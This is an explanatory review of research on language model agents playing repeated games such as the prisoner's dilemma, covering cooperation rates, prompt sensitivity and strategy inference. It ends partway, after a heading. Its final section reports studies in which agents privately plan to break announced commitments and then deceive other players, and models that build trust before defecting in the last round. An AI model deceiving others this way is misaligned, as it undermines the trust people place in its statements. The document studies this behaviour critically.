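# Emergent behaviour in games between language model agents, and how it and the agents' language have been measured

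## How language models are made to play games, and what can be measured

In game theory, a game is any situation in which the result of one player's action depends on what the other players do. Chess, wage bargaining and arms races are all games. Since about 2023, researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots, play games against one another: dilemmas of trust, auctions, haggling over a price, sharing scarce water, and parlour games such as Werewolf, in which some players hide who they are. The researchers report behaviour that nobody programmed, including cooperation, deception, shared conventions and price collusion. Most of these studies examine the models' choices. Fewer examine whether the models' actions match their announcements, and fewer still examine the language of those announcements.

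A language model agent is a language model that receives a text description of a situation, chooses actions and may send messages to the other players. Its choices are hard to interpret unless one knows what the game rewards.

### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Two players, A and B, each decide once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's decision. A payoff is the number of points a player receives for a given combination of choices. In the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

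| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the choice that earns a player the most against a given choice by the other player. If B cooperates, A gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defection is therefore A's best reply either way, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best reply to the others', so no player gains by changing alone. Here the only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Games like this are called social dilemmas, because each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

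In a repeated game, the same players meet for several rounds and can see the earlier ones, so a player can punish a defection or reward cooperation later. Whether this encourages cooperation depends on what the players know about when the game ends. If both know there will be exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth, because no round follows it and it is the same as the one-off game. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts ten rounds of defection and 10 points for each player, where steady cooperation would have earned each 30. It assumes that both players are rational and that each can count on the other to reason the same way.

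The argument starts from the last round, so it doesn't apply when the players don't know which round that is. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability *p*, and B cooperates until A defects and then defects for good, a strategy called GRIM. If A always cooperates, A can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. If A defects at once, A gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is at least one half, which means an expected length of at least two rounds. A sentence in the prompt about the number of rounds can therefore change what theory predicts.

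People have never followed the prediction closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that in 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash commented that human players could not be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. A language model that cooperates in a game of known length departs from the equilibrium but acts as people do, and it was trained on text that people wrote.

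### Putting the game to a model

Researchers turn the payoff table into a text prompt, the conversion that Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, describe for the simplest games. The rest is bookkeeping, and ordinary code does it. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put it, an agent consists of a model plus a harness, the code that builds each prompt, processes the answer and keeps track of the state. A repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages runs roughly like this:

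1. The harness sends each model the rules: who is playing, which options there are, how many points each combination brings and perhaps how many rounds remain. The researcher may replace "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters.
2. It adds the history, for instance that in round one the model chose to cooperate, the other player defected, and the model received 0 points.
3. If the design allows talk, each model writes a message and the harness delivers it to the other.
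4. Each model replies with a choice, which the harness extracts by searching the reply for a permitted word or letter. Some replies contain neither, and the researcher needs a rule for those: ask again, discard the game, or count a default move.
5. The harness works out the payoffs, adds the round to the history and returns to the second step.

The model's weights do not change between rounds, so its only information about earlier rounds is the text the harness puts back into the prompt, either a full transcript or a summary.

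Messages in such games are usually cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't change the payoffs and players don't have to do what they say. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate may be a bluff, because defecting is the best choice whether or not the other player cooperates. In the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a deer together or a hare alone, a promise to cooperate can be useful information, because hunting the deer is the best choice if the other hunter does the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that players who talk beforehand can reassure each other that the risk is low.

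Small changes to the harness can change the results a lot. In the game Bach or Stravinsky, two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, and people usually end up taking turns. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the older model GPT-4 could predict this turn-taking when asked, but kept choosing its own preferred option when it played. It coordinated better when the prompt told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. The same researchers also describe tests on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which an agent with GPT-4-turbo scored about half the maximum when the harness added steps for reasoning about the partner's beliefs and checking each move, and almost nothing without them. Results also vary by chance, because models pick their words partly at random and an odd reply in an early round stays in the history for every later round. A single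 game is therefore weak evidence, and researchers run each condition many times.

Researchers also have to decide who plays whom. The players can be copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (a mixed group). *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used both, pairing each of eight small open models with itself and with the other seven. Self-play is convenient, but two copies with the same prompt and no randomness make the same move, so only mutual cooperation (3, 3) and mutual defection (1, 1) can occur. A high rate of mutual cooperation may then show only that the model tends to cooperate, with no reciprocity involved. Mixed groups break this symmetry, but a result may then be due to one model, its partner or the combination.

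### What "emergent" can mean

Reports of emergent behaviour use "emergent" in at least three senses, and evidence that a behaviour is emergent in one sense does not show that it is emergent in the others.

"Emergent" most often describes a regularity in play that the agents were not prompted to produce. To show that a behaviour is unprompted, a researcher has to remove every instruction that points towards it and run the game again. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers, suggests that many studies would fail this test. Six recent models, acting as judges, flagged 50.6% of the prompts for steering the agents, but this figure is uncertain because one judge passed 28% of the prompts and another 73%. By the audit's own coding, only 13.3% of the studies of hidden-role games were free of steering. This is unsurprising, since the rules of such games give some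 players a reason to lie, so deception in Werewolf is not unprompted even if it is skilful.

A neutral prompt is not enough either, because the models' training data describes the famous experiments. When the auditors showed the six models only a study's instructions, the models correctly inferred its purpose in 65.2% of cases. They did so most often for strategic games, where 82.7% of studies were recognised by at least half of the models. All the studies of ultimatum and dictator games, in which one player proposes or dictates how to split a sum, were recognised by at least half.

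A model can recognise an experiment without behaving differently because of it, so the five experiments that the auditors re-ran are better evidence than the percentages. One had reported that agents come to believe fake news, but its prompt told them to show confirmation bias. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of believers fell from 56% to 33%. In another, agents arranged their friendships in the balanced patterns that a sociological theory predicts. The share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% when the agents had to infer from conversation who was friends with whom. Two other effects changed under neutral designs, while the fifth, a pattern in how friendship networks grow, persisted. None of the five experiments was a game with payoffs, so the size of the problem in dilemmas and bargaining is unknown.

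When agents settle on a norm, it may have emerged from their interaction or come from their training data. As van Duijn and colleagues warn, it is hard to tell which without a test. For games, the obvious test is to change the payoffs, story and labels until the textbook answer no longer fits, and see whether the agents' behaviour follows the new payoffs.

A stronger claim is that the behaviour exists only in interaction. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) defines emergent systemic risk as a harmful collective property that arises from interaction and that tests of single models cannot reveal. The control is to test the agents alone, or against a scripted opponent, with the same prompt. If a model cooperates as often with a script that moves at random as it does with other agents, its cooperation comes from the model and not from the interaction. Experiments with naming games, in which agents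 have to agree on a word, come closer to showing behaviour that exists only in interaction, because groups developed a collective bias towards certain words although the individual agents had appeared unbiased.

Where no single-agent version of the task exists, one can scramble the data instead. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not talk or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react alike, the total swings back and forth past the target, so the group needs members who behave differently from one another. One of Riedl's tests computes

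S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is the group's error in round *t*, Xₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess measured from an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive S means that the group's error predicts the next error better than the individual guesses do, even when one adds up what each guess predicts by itself. (The reverse does not hold. Agents that carry the same information make the sum too large, and S can be negative although the group is coordinating.) Riedl then compared the real games with shuffled ones. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, and the other kept each agent's own sequence but shifted it in time against the rest. An effect that is just as large in the shuffled data does not come from coordination.

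Riedl found signs of synergy in all conditions, but the agents needed both a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do before they complemented each other in a way that served the goal. A prompt produced this coordination even though it exists only in the group, so a behaviour can pass the test for interaction and still fail the test for being unprompted.

The third use comes from research on scaling, where an ability is emergent if weaker models lack it and stronger ones have it. Here the control is a range of models under one harness, with the same prompts and settings. As the Hanabi result shows, if a strong model had helpful extra steps and a weak model did not, the gap between them would be poor evidence of a difference between the models. Checking that the weaker models understand the rules and answer in the required format also helps, since a model will look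 uncooperative if it simply cannot state a legal move. Recognition also complicates the comparison, because a behaviour that appears in the newest models might reflect better knowledge of the literature on games. The PIMMUR auditors found a recognition rate of 50.8% in a pilot review of 39 papers with an earlier generation of models, and 65.2% later, but the two samples of studies differ, so the rise is only suggestive.

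### Choices, promises and wording

Suppose A writes "I'll cooperate again" before round four, but then defects while B cooperates. A study can record three things about this round.

When A defects and B cooperates, a study can record their choices and payoffs, 5 for A and 0 for B. Over many rounds, these records can be used to calculate how often the models cooperate and how far their play is from the equilibrium, or to rank the models. Choices and payoffs are easy to count and to compare with human data, but they are the same whether A broke a promise to cooperate or had openly said it would defect.

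Researchers can also record whether an agent's message matched its choice. Commitment breaking is when an agent takes an action other than the one it publicly announced. Measuring this takes more work because a person or another model has to decide which messages contain a commitment, and some, such as "Let's aim for a good result", do not clearly promise anything.

A study can also treat the messages as text, by measuring how many different words they contain, how often phrases recur and how close in meaning each message is to the next. For example, two pairs of agents might cooperate for ten rounds and keep every promise, but one pair exchanges the same sentence ten times while the other argues about fairness, proposes a plan for the last round and apologises for a misunderstanding. Both pairs make the same choices and are equally honest, so only a measurement of the text can distinguish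 them.

Such measurements are rare. Pandey and colleagues write that games between language models have revealed many emergent capabilities, but that "the linguistic diversity of these interactions has not been sufficiently quantified". They say earlier studies concentrated on behaviour or success at the task and often overlooked the structure of the language. They propose CORE, a score for the variety of a dialogue. Their study does not measure play, however, because the agents only talk. A one-line prompt tells each pair to solve a puzzle together, to outwit an opponent in a negotiation or to chat, and the harness records no moves and awards no points.

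Linguistic diversity here means the variety of words, phrases and meanings in the agents' messages, not the number of human languages in use, which is what the term often refers to elsewhere. A dialogue entirely in English can therefore score high or low. Linguistic diversity does not measure honesty or skill. Low diversity may be a sign of mode collapse, the shrinking of a model's output to a few repeated patterns, but two agents that have found a good arrangement may also repeat themselves because they have little new to say.

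## Experiments that record only the choices

The simplest experiments record the agents' moves and leave out messages, which can change how much the agents cooperate. An early example is *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). Its 2023 preprint covered GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version covers five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, its predecessors text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. The models played each other and copies of themselves in ten-round games with two players and two options each.

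In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 10 and left the other with 0. Against a scripted opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the rest. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it is also the highest-scoring response to the first defection, because defecting against a cooperator for nine rounds earns 90 points and cooperating would have earned 72. When GPT-4 was told the opponent's plan in the prompt, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95. This opponent never retaliates, so a player with a grudge and a player who exploits a harmless partner would make the same moves. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when it was told in the prompt that other players sometimes make mistakes.

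Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could predict turn-taking in Bach or Stravinsky, which they call the battle of the sexes, but did not take turns itself. The two players scored 10 and 7 points if they agreed on one option, 7 and 10 if they agreed on the other, and nothing if they disagreed. When GPT-4 played against a script that alternated between the options, it matched the script's choice in half of the rounds, and in 80% when the prompt asked it to predict the script's move first. Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play the battle of the sexes and the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. The step improved coordination in the battle of the sexes and slightly raised joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It also made people more likely to believe they were playing a human.

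Later models differ from GPT-4 and from each other. In the repeated battle of the sexes in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end, GPT-4o reached a moderate level and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. GPT-4 played the last round of a game like any other, but several later models abruptly changed how they played in the last round.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

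*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The data cover 51,906 trials, each one complete game, and 826,990 decisions. Every prompt gave the payoffs in words, the full history and the number of rounds. The options had neutral letters as labels, and the harness shuffled the order of the options in every round.

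In one part of the study, sixteen mostly small models played each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials for each pairing and game. In the other, nine larger models played only the scripted opponents, with one trial for each pairing and game. The number of trials per model therefore ranges from 304 for Gemini 3 Pro to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Coordination hardly varied. The models' choices matched the other player's in 62% to 85% of rounds, with a standard deviation of only 6% of the mean. Affonso takes this and similar results for auctions and guessing games as a sign of shared strategic competence. But the average is hard to interpret because it includes matching pennies. In that game, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so two competent players match only half of the time.

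Affonso also writes that the models come close to the equilibrium of matching pennies, where each player picks either option with equal probability. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that models without a randomising tool make nearly the same choice every time, and that the choice depends on their own prize and on which option the prompt lists first. Both findings could be true, because if a model always picks the first option and the harness shuffles the order, its recorded choices will split evenly without the model randomising.

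Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. The models' rates are a loose measure of cooperation because they pool ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three others. In the harshest version of the dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points, so two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points each per round. That is more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, but their cooperation rate would be only 50%.

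The table gives Affonso's percentages for five models. The third and fourth columns show how often a model cooperated right after the other player cooperated or defected.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
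| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

### Trends across generations

Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while among Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI series runs from GPT-4o Mini through GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5 Nano, so two of its four steps lead to a smaller model of the same generation. The Mini models alone still fell steeply, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%, but that is an eightfold drop, compared with 33-fold for the whole series. By the study's own rates, a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection roughly double, from 50% to 94%, rather than increase 33-fold as Affonso warns. OpenAI's larger models show no steady trend, with GPT-4.1 cooperating 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%.

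The Google comparison is cleaner because cooperation rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8% across three Flash models in the same part of the study. But the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro, 35.7% against 56.2%. Affonso's claim that the developer predicts cooperation better than anything else also looks too strong, because Google's and OpenAI's models cover almost the same wide range of cooperation rates and three of the seven developers have only one model in the study.

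Comparing small models with large ones is harder still, because they faced different opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 30 points less than the four larger Claude models, and Affonso links the gap to capability. After the first round, however, Opus 4.6's opponents had just cooperated in 72% of cases and Haiku's in only 50%. Both models respond strongly to the last move. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after cooperation and 5.1% after defection. If Opus had kept its own two rates but faced Haiku's opponents, it would have cooperated in about

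0.50 × 92.8% + 0.50 × 4.5% ≈ 49%

of rounds, compared with 37% for Haiku by the same calculation. The gap shrinks from 32 points to 12. This correction is rough, because a model's own moves affect how often its opponents cooperate, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the opponents. It makes no difference to GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperates whatever the other player does.

### The last round

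Backward induction predicts defection in every round, but people cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated in 56% to 59% of last rounds, while Sonnet 4.5's rate dropped to 32%. Cooperation fell from 54% in round nine to zero in round ten for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 47% to 1.5% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro played 61 games, too many for chance to explain its drop.

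Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, while the Gemini models build a reputation and exploit it once nobody can punish them. He concedes that the Claude models may not be applying backward induction, and the figures fit that explanation about as well. Opus 4.6 cooperated slightly more in round ten than in round nine, as one would expect of a player that copies its opponent's last move and ignores the round number. Asking the model which move would earn it more in the last round would help distinguish the two explanations. Akata and colleagues did something similar when they asked GPT-4 to predict its opponent.

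Affonso also counted words in the reasoning that the models wrote each round. The Gemini 3 models often used "trust" and "reputation" up to round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. Studies of choices rarely examine language. A model that defects is likely to write about defecting, so the change in vocabulary doesn't show that the reasoning caused the choice.

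### From moves to a strategy

A strategy can be described simply by how often a player cooperates after the other player cooperates and after the other player defects. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, would have rates of 100% and 0%. Affonso calls Opus 4.6 a strict reciprocator because it comes close to this. He calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, and compares them to GRIM, because they almost never cooperate after a defection. But tit-for-tat doesn't cooperate right after a defection either. The two strategies differ only once the other player goes back to cooperating, when tit-for-tat cooperates again and GRIM does not. Rates based only on the previous round can't show this difference. The cut-offs are also inconsistent, since GPT-4.1 counts as a strict reciprocator with a 1.5% rate of cooperation after defection, and Gemini 3 Pro counts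 as a grudge-holder with 2.8%.

A full sequence of moves contains more information. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) defines another strategy, win-stay-lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. In the table, C is cooperation, D is defection, and the last three columns give the move each strategy would have made at that point.

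| Round | A | B | A's points | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay-lose-shift | GRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3 | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | D | 0 | C | C | C |
| 3 | D | C | 5 | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | C | D | D |
| 5 | C | C | 3 | D | C | D |

After three rounds, all three strategies fit A's moves. In round four, tit-for-tat would have cooperated because B had just cooperated, but A defected again after earning 5 points. In round five, A switched to cooperation after earning only 1 point, which GRIM would never do. Only win-stay-lose-shift fits all five moves.

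To turn this into a probability, suppose that players depart from their strategy in 5% of moves, and that always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift are equally likely at the start. Win-stay-lose-shift has no mismatches, so the probability that it would produce A's moves is 0.95⁵, or 0.77. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate have two mismatches each, which gives 0.95³ × 0.05², or 0.002. Always-defect has three and is even less likely. Win-stay-lose-shift therefore has a probability of about 99%, though adding GRIM to the candidates would lower it to 94%. If A and B had cooperated throughout, always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift would have a probability of a third each, no matter how long the game lasted.

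Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a neural network to do this kind of labelling. They generated games with the same four strategies, with and without 5% random errors, and recorded the outcome of each round as mutual cooperation, mutual defection, exploiting or being exploited. The network labelled about 94% of the noisy games correctly. They then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept only the labels it gave a probability above 0.9. Win-stay-lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), always-cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%) and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9%).

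These shares are only a rough guide to the agents' strategies. The 94% accuracy holds for games that the four strategies produced, but a language model may follow none of them. Huynh and colleagues gave ambiguous games every label that fitted the moves, so a game of steady cooperation can count towards three strategies. The default set-up also gives each agent a "cooperative" or "selfish" personality, so the strategy found in the moves may partly result from the prompt. The paper is also inconsistent about Llama, because its results show mostly win-stay-lose-shift but its conclusion describes the model as frequently defaulting to always-defect.

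Choosing better opponents would remove some of the ambiguity. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), three older models played opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability, so the models met defections even if they never defected themselves. The models rarely defected first, so against opponents that defect only in retaliation, they would have stayed in unbroken cooperation, where most of the candidate strategies look the same.

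### Same game, different prompt

If a model has a stable disposition, rewording the prompt should not change its choices much. Akata and colleagues changed the option letters, the order of the options, the currency and the cover story, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions. They had left out several small open models, though, because these chose whichever option came first more than 95% of the time.

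In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that newer open models can have a similar weakness. He tested twelve models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 for the prisoner's dilemma. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered it by 99 points, from complete cooperation to almost none. Across the dilemma and two kinds of group game, changes that only rearranged the same information had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes to the content, such as adding a selfish persona.

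More runs with the same prompt would not reveal this problem. Qwen3-8B cooperated in every round of all 30 of its baseline games, but its behaviour changed when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Affonso shuffled the labels and order, which does protect his averages against the listing effect. He also planned versions with cover stories, stated goals and personalities, but did not run them at scale.

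The evidence for an effect of the prompt's language is weaker. In the main text of Huynh and colleagues' paper, Arabic prompts produce the most always-defect labels, followed by Vietnamese. In the appendix, English produces the most, and Vietnamese has the most unconditional cooperation. The two analyses may use different labelling rules, but if so, the effect depends on the rule as much as on the language. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also have misunderstood the task in one condition. When the prompt was in Vietnamese and the numbers were a tenth of their usual size, it seemed to maximise penalties that it was supposed to minimise, which would look like selfishness in a record of choices alone.

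### Strategy or recall

The evidence that these patterns are strategy is that the models respond to events in the game. Opus 4.6 cooperates twenty times as often after cooperation as after defection, which a fixed habit would not produce. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played against 240 classical strategies and adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy during a game. Constant play is harder to interpret. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) points out that in games played over many hands, a model with no memory of earlier hands gets the same prompt each time, so a repeated action may be a policy or a reflex. Adding memory made the models' actions less constant in 9 of 13 testable comparisons.

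Models may be relying on recall, because they usually recognise these famous experiments. A model could have learned to defect in the last round without working out why. Recall does not rule out strategy, since people can learn tit-for-tat from books and then use it sensibly.

Models can recognise a familiar game under a new cover story. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised games such as noughts and crosses and Nim without changing their structure. The models played about as well as before, which suggests that they had not memorised particular positions. But their reasoning often named the original game, so they may still have been recalling its general strategy.

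Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs. In one version of the repeated dilemma, cooperation earned more whatever the other player did, yet three of ten models still defected in the final round. This is hard to explain unless they were following a learned script. He also changed the ultimatum game, in which a responder accepts or rejects a proposed share of 100 points. Rejection normally leaves both players with nothing, but here it gave the responder 40 points, so a responder trying to maximise points should reject any offer below 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, so its limit was about a third of the total, near the point where people tend to refuse. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, including offers of 10. Only a small version of DeepSeek R1, the one model in the group with special training in reasoning, rejected nearly all offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more.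 One model is too few to show that reasoning training made the difference, but its choices show that a language model can follow unfamiliar payoffs.

Affonso's four prisoner's dilemmas have different payoffs, but defection is the best reply in all of them, so a model would make the same move whether it had memorised the answer or calculated it. His evidence therefore doesn't show which of these explains why Gemini 3 Pro stops cooperating in round ten. Running the same model in Bin Tareaf's version, where last-round defection loses points, would test this directly.

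## Experiments that compare messages with actions

When agents can send messages, researchers can compare what they promise with what they do. The promises are not binding, but economists have worked out when players should take such "cheap talk" seriously.

### When free messages carry information

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who doesn't. The employer wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her, she gains nothing by lying and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the claim carries no information.

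Shared interests make informative talk possible but don't guarantee it. If the employer ignores everything Sally says, she has no reason to choose her words with care, and if her words have nothing to do with her ability, the employer is right to ignore them. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin find it implausible among people who share a language, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe what she said. In theory, informative talk also doesn't have to use words in their usual sense. Sally could say "low" when her ability is high and "high" when it is low, and an employer who knew this would still give her the right job.

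When interests conflict only in part, vague messages can still be credible, as Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed. Suppose Sally's ability *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, she wants the employer to believe it is *t* + *b*, and she dislikes errors in either direction equally. The employer can't trust an exact figure, because she would inflate it. But suppose she says only "low" if her ability is below some border *x* and "high" if it is above. The employer's best guesses are then *x*/2 and (1 + *x*)/2. At the border she must be indifferent between the two messages, so the belief she wants has to lie halfway between these guesses:

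*x* + *b* = *x*/2 + 1/4, and therefore *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, "low" covers the bottom 30% of abilities and "high" covers the rest. If *b* is 0.25 or more, there is no border and the message conveys no information. In general, the closer the two sides' interests are, the more a message can convey.

Language model agents mostly talk about what they will do rather than about facts that only they know, but their incentives also give others reason to doubt them. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once is no more credible than Sally's claim to the better-paid job. Repeating the game can make promises more credible, because a player who lies may lose the other player's cooperation in later rounds.

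### A plan, an announcement and a move

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games in groups of five. Each game lasted ten rounds, and each round had three stages:

1. Each agent privately wrote down the action it intended, what it would announce and how it would react to the others.
2. The agents announced an action one after another, with a short message. Later speakers saw the earlier announcements.
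3. Each agent chose its real move without seeing the others' moves.

The agents then saw everyone's announcements, moves and payoffs, and gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5. The harness added these scores to the next planning prompt. In 18 conditions all five agents were the same model, and in the other 108 the group mixed two models. Each condition had 20 games of 10 rounds, for a total of 126,000 agent-rounds across the 126 conditions.

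Shi and colleagues call a broken commitment premeditated if the private plan already differed from the announcement, and define the premeditation rate as

PR = (rounds in which move ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (rounds in which move ≠ announcement)

An agent that announces cooperation and then defects adds to both counts if it planned to defect, but only to the lower one if it planned to cooperate. In games with more than two actions, the formula doesn't quite match the written description. If an agent plans to catch five fish, announces two and catches four, the formula counts the break as premeditated, although Shi and colleagues write that they exclude such cases.

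The table shows the percentage of announcements that each model broke when it played with copies of itself. The premeditation rate, calculated from the study's published shares, is in brackets.

| Game | Rules for five players | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or an expensive dish and pay a fifth of the bill | 96.7 (100) | 26.7 (98) | 98.4 (100) |
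| El Farol Bar | Going earns 10 if at most two go, otherwise −5; staying home earns 0 | 49.3 (32) | 36.6 (74) | 98.6 (100) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish; all get nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2 (54) | 53.8 (89) | 10.1 (28) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteers get 0; the rest get 1 if anyone volunteers, otherwise −5 | 29.2 (4) | 61.9 (44) | 65.7 (87) |
| Public Goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens in a pool, which grows by half before an equal split | 25.5 (92) | 19.8 (92) | 87.6 (95) |
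| Weakest Link | Earn three times the group's lowest effort minus twice your own | 15.3 (76) | 0.0 (none) | 25.0 (75) |

The 0% and 98.6% that Shi and colleagues give as the range for the same model come from two different models, Claude and Llama respectively. Each model's own range is still wide, so its rate in one game does little to predict its rate in another. Their claim that most broken announcements are premeditated holds for 13 of the 17 pairs of model and game with any breaks. Three of the four exceptions are in El Farol and the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the best move depends on what the others do, so an agent that has just heard four announcements may have good reason to change its mind.

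### Two ways to break a promise at dinner

In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 points to the person who eats it and costs 8, while the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If all five order the cheap dish, each earns 5 − 2 = 3 points. If all order the expensive one, each earns 10 − 8 = 2. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more points from the dish and pays only a fifth of the extra cost, 1.2 points, for a net gain of 3.8 whatever the others order. The other four diners also pay 1.2 points more each.

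The GPT agents announced the cheap dish in almost every round but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99. Both groups broke nearly all their announcements, but the rate of broken announcements doesn't show how this affected the other diners. Every other diner earned 1.2 points less when a GPT agent broke an announcement than if the agent had followed it, and 1.2 points more when a Llama agent broke one.

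A measure of harmful deception would therefore have to include who gains, who loses and whether anyone believed the announcement. On a scale where 1 means that the other agent will definitely lie or defect, the GPT agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.17 and the Llama agents 1.07, so few of the false announcements after the first round can have misled anybody. The Llama agents gave these low scores while treating each other very well, so "trust" here concerns words more than conduct.

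The Llama agents nearly always announced the same selfish order and then made the same considerate one. Their announcements could be a reversed code, like Sally's "low" for high ability, but they could equally be babble. In a code, the message changes when the action does, and the agents' orders varied too little to test this. The messages sent with the announcements might show why the agents announced one order and made another, but Shi and colleagues compare only the stated actions and do not analyse the wording.

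The private plans are also weak evidence of intent. A model writes a plan because it is prompted to, and the prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two can differ. The harness then repeats the plan in the prompts for the announcement and the move, so an agent that carries out its plan may have had a settled intention or may just be staying consistent with the text in its prompt. Shi and colleagues call the premeditation self-reported. Hiding the plan before the final choice, or replacing it with another agent's, would show how much the text itself affects the choice. The broken announcements are also partly prompted, because the final prompt requests the agent's "ACTUAL action" and describes the choice as private.

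### Honesty over ten rounds

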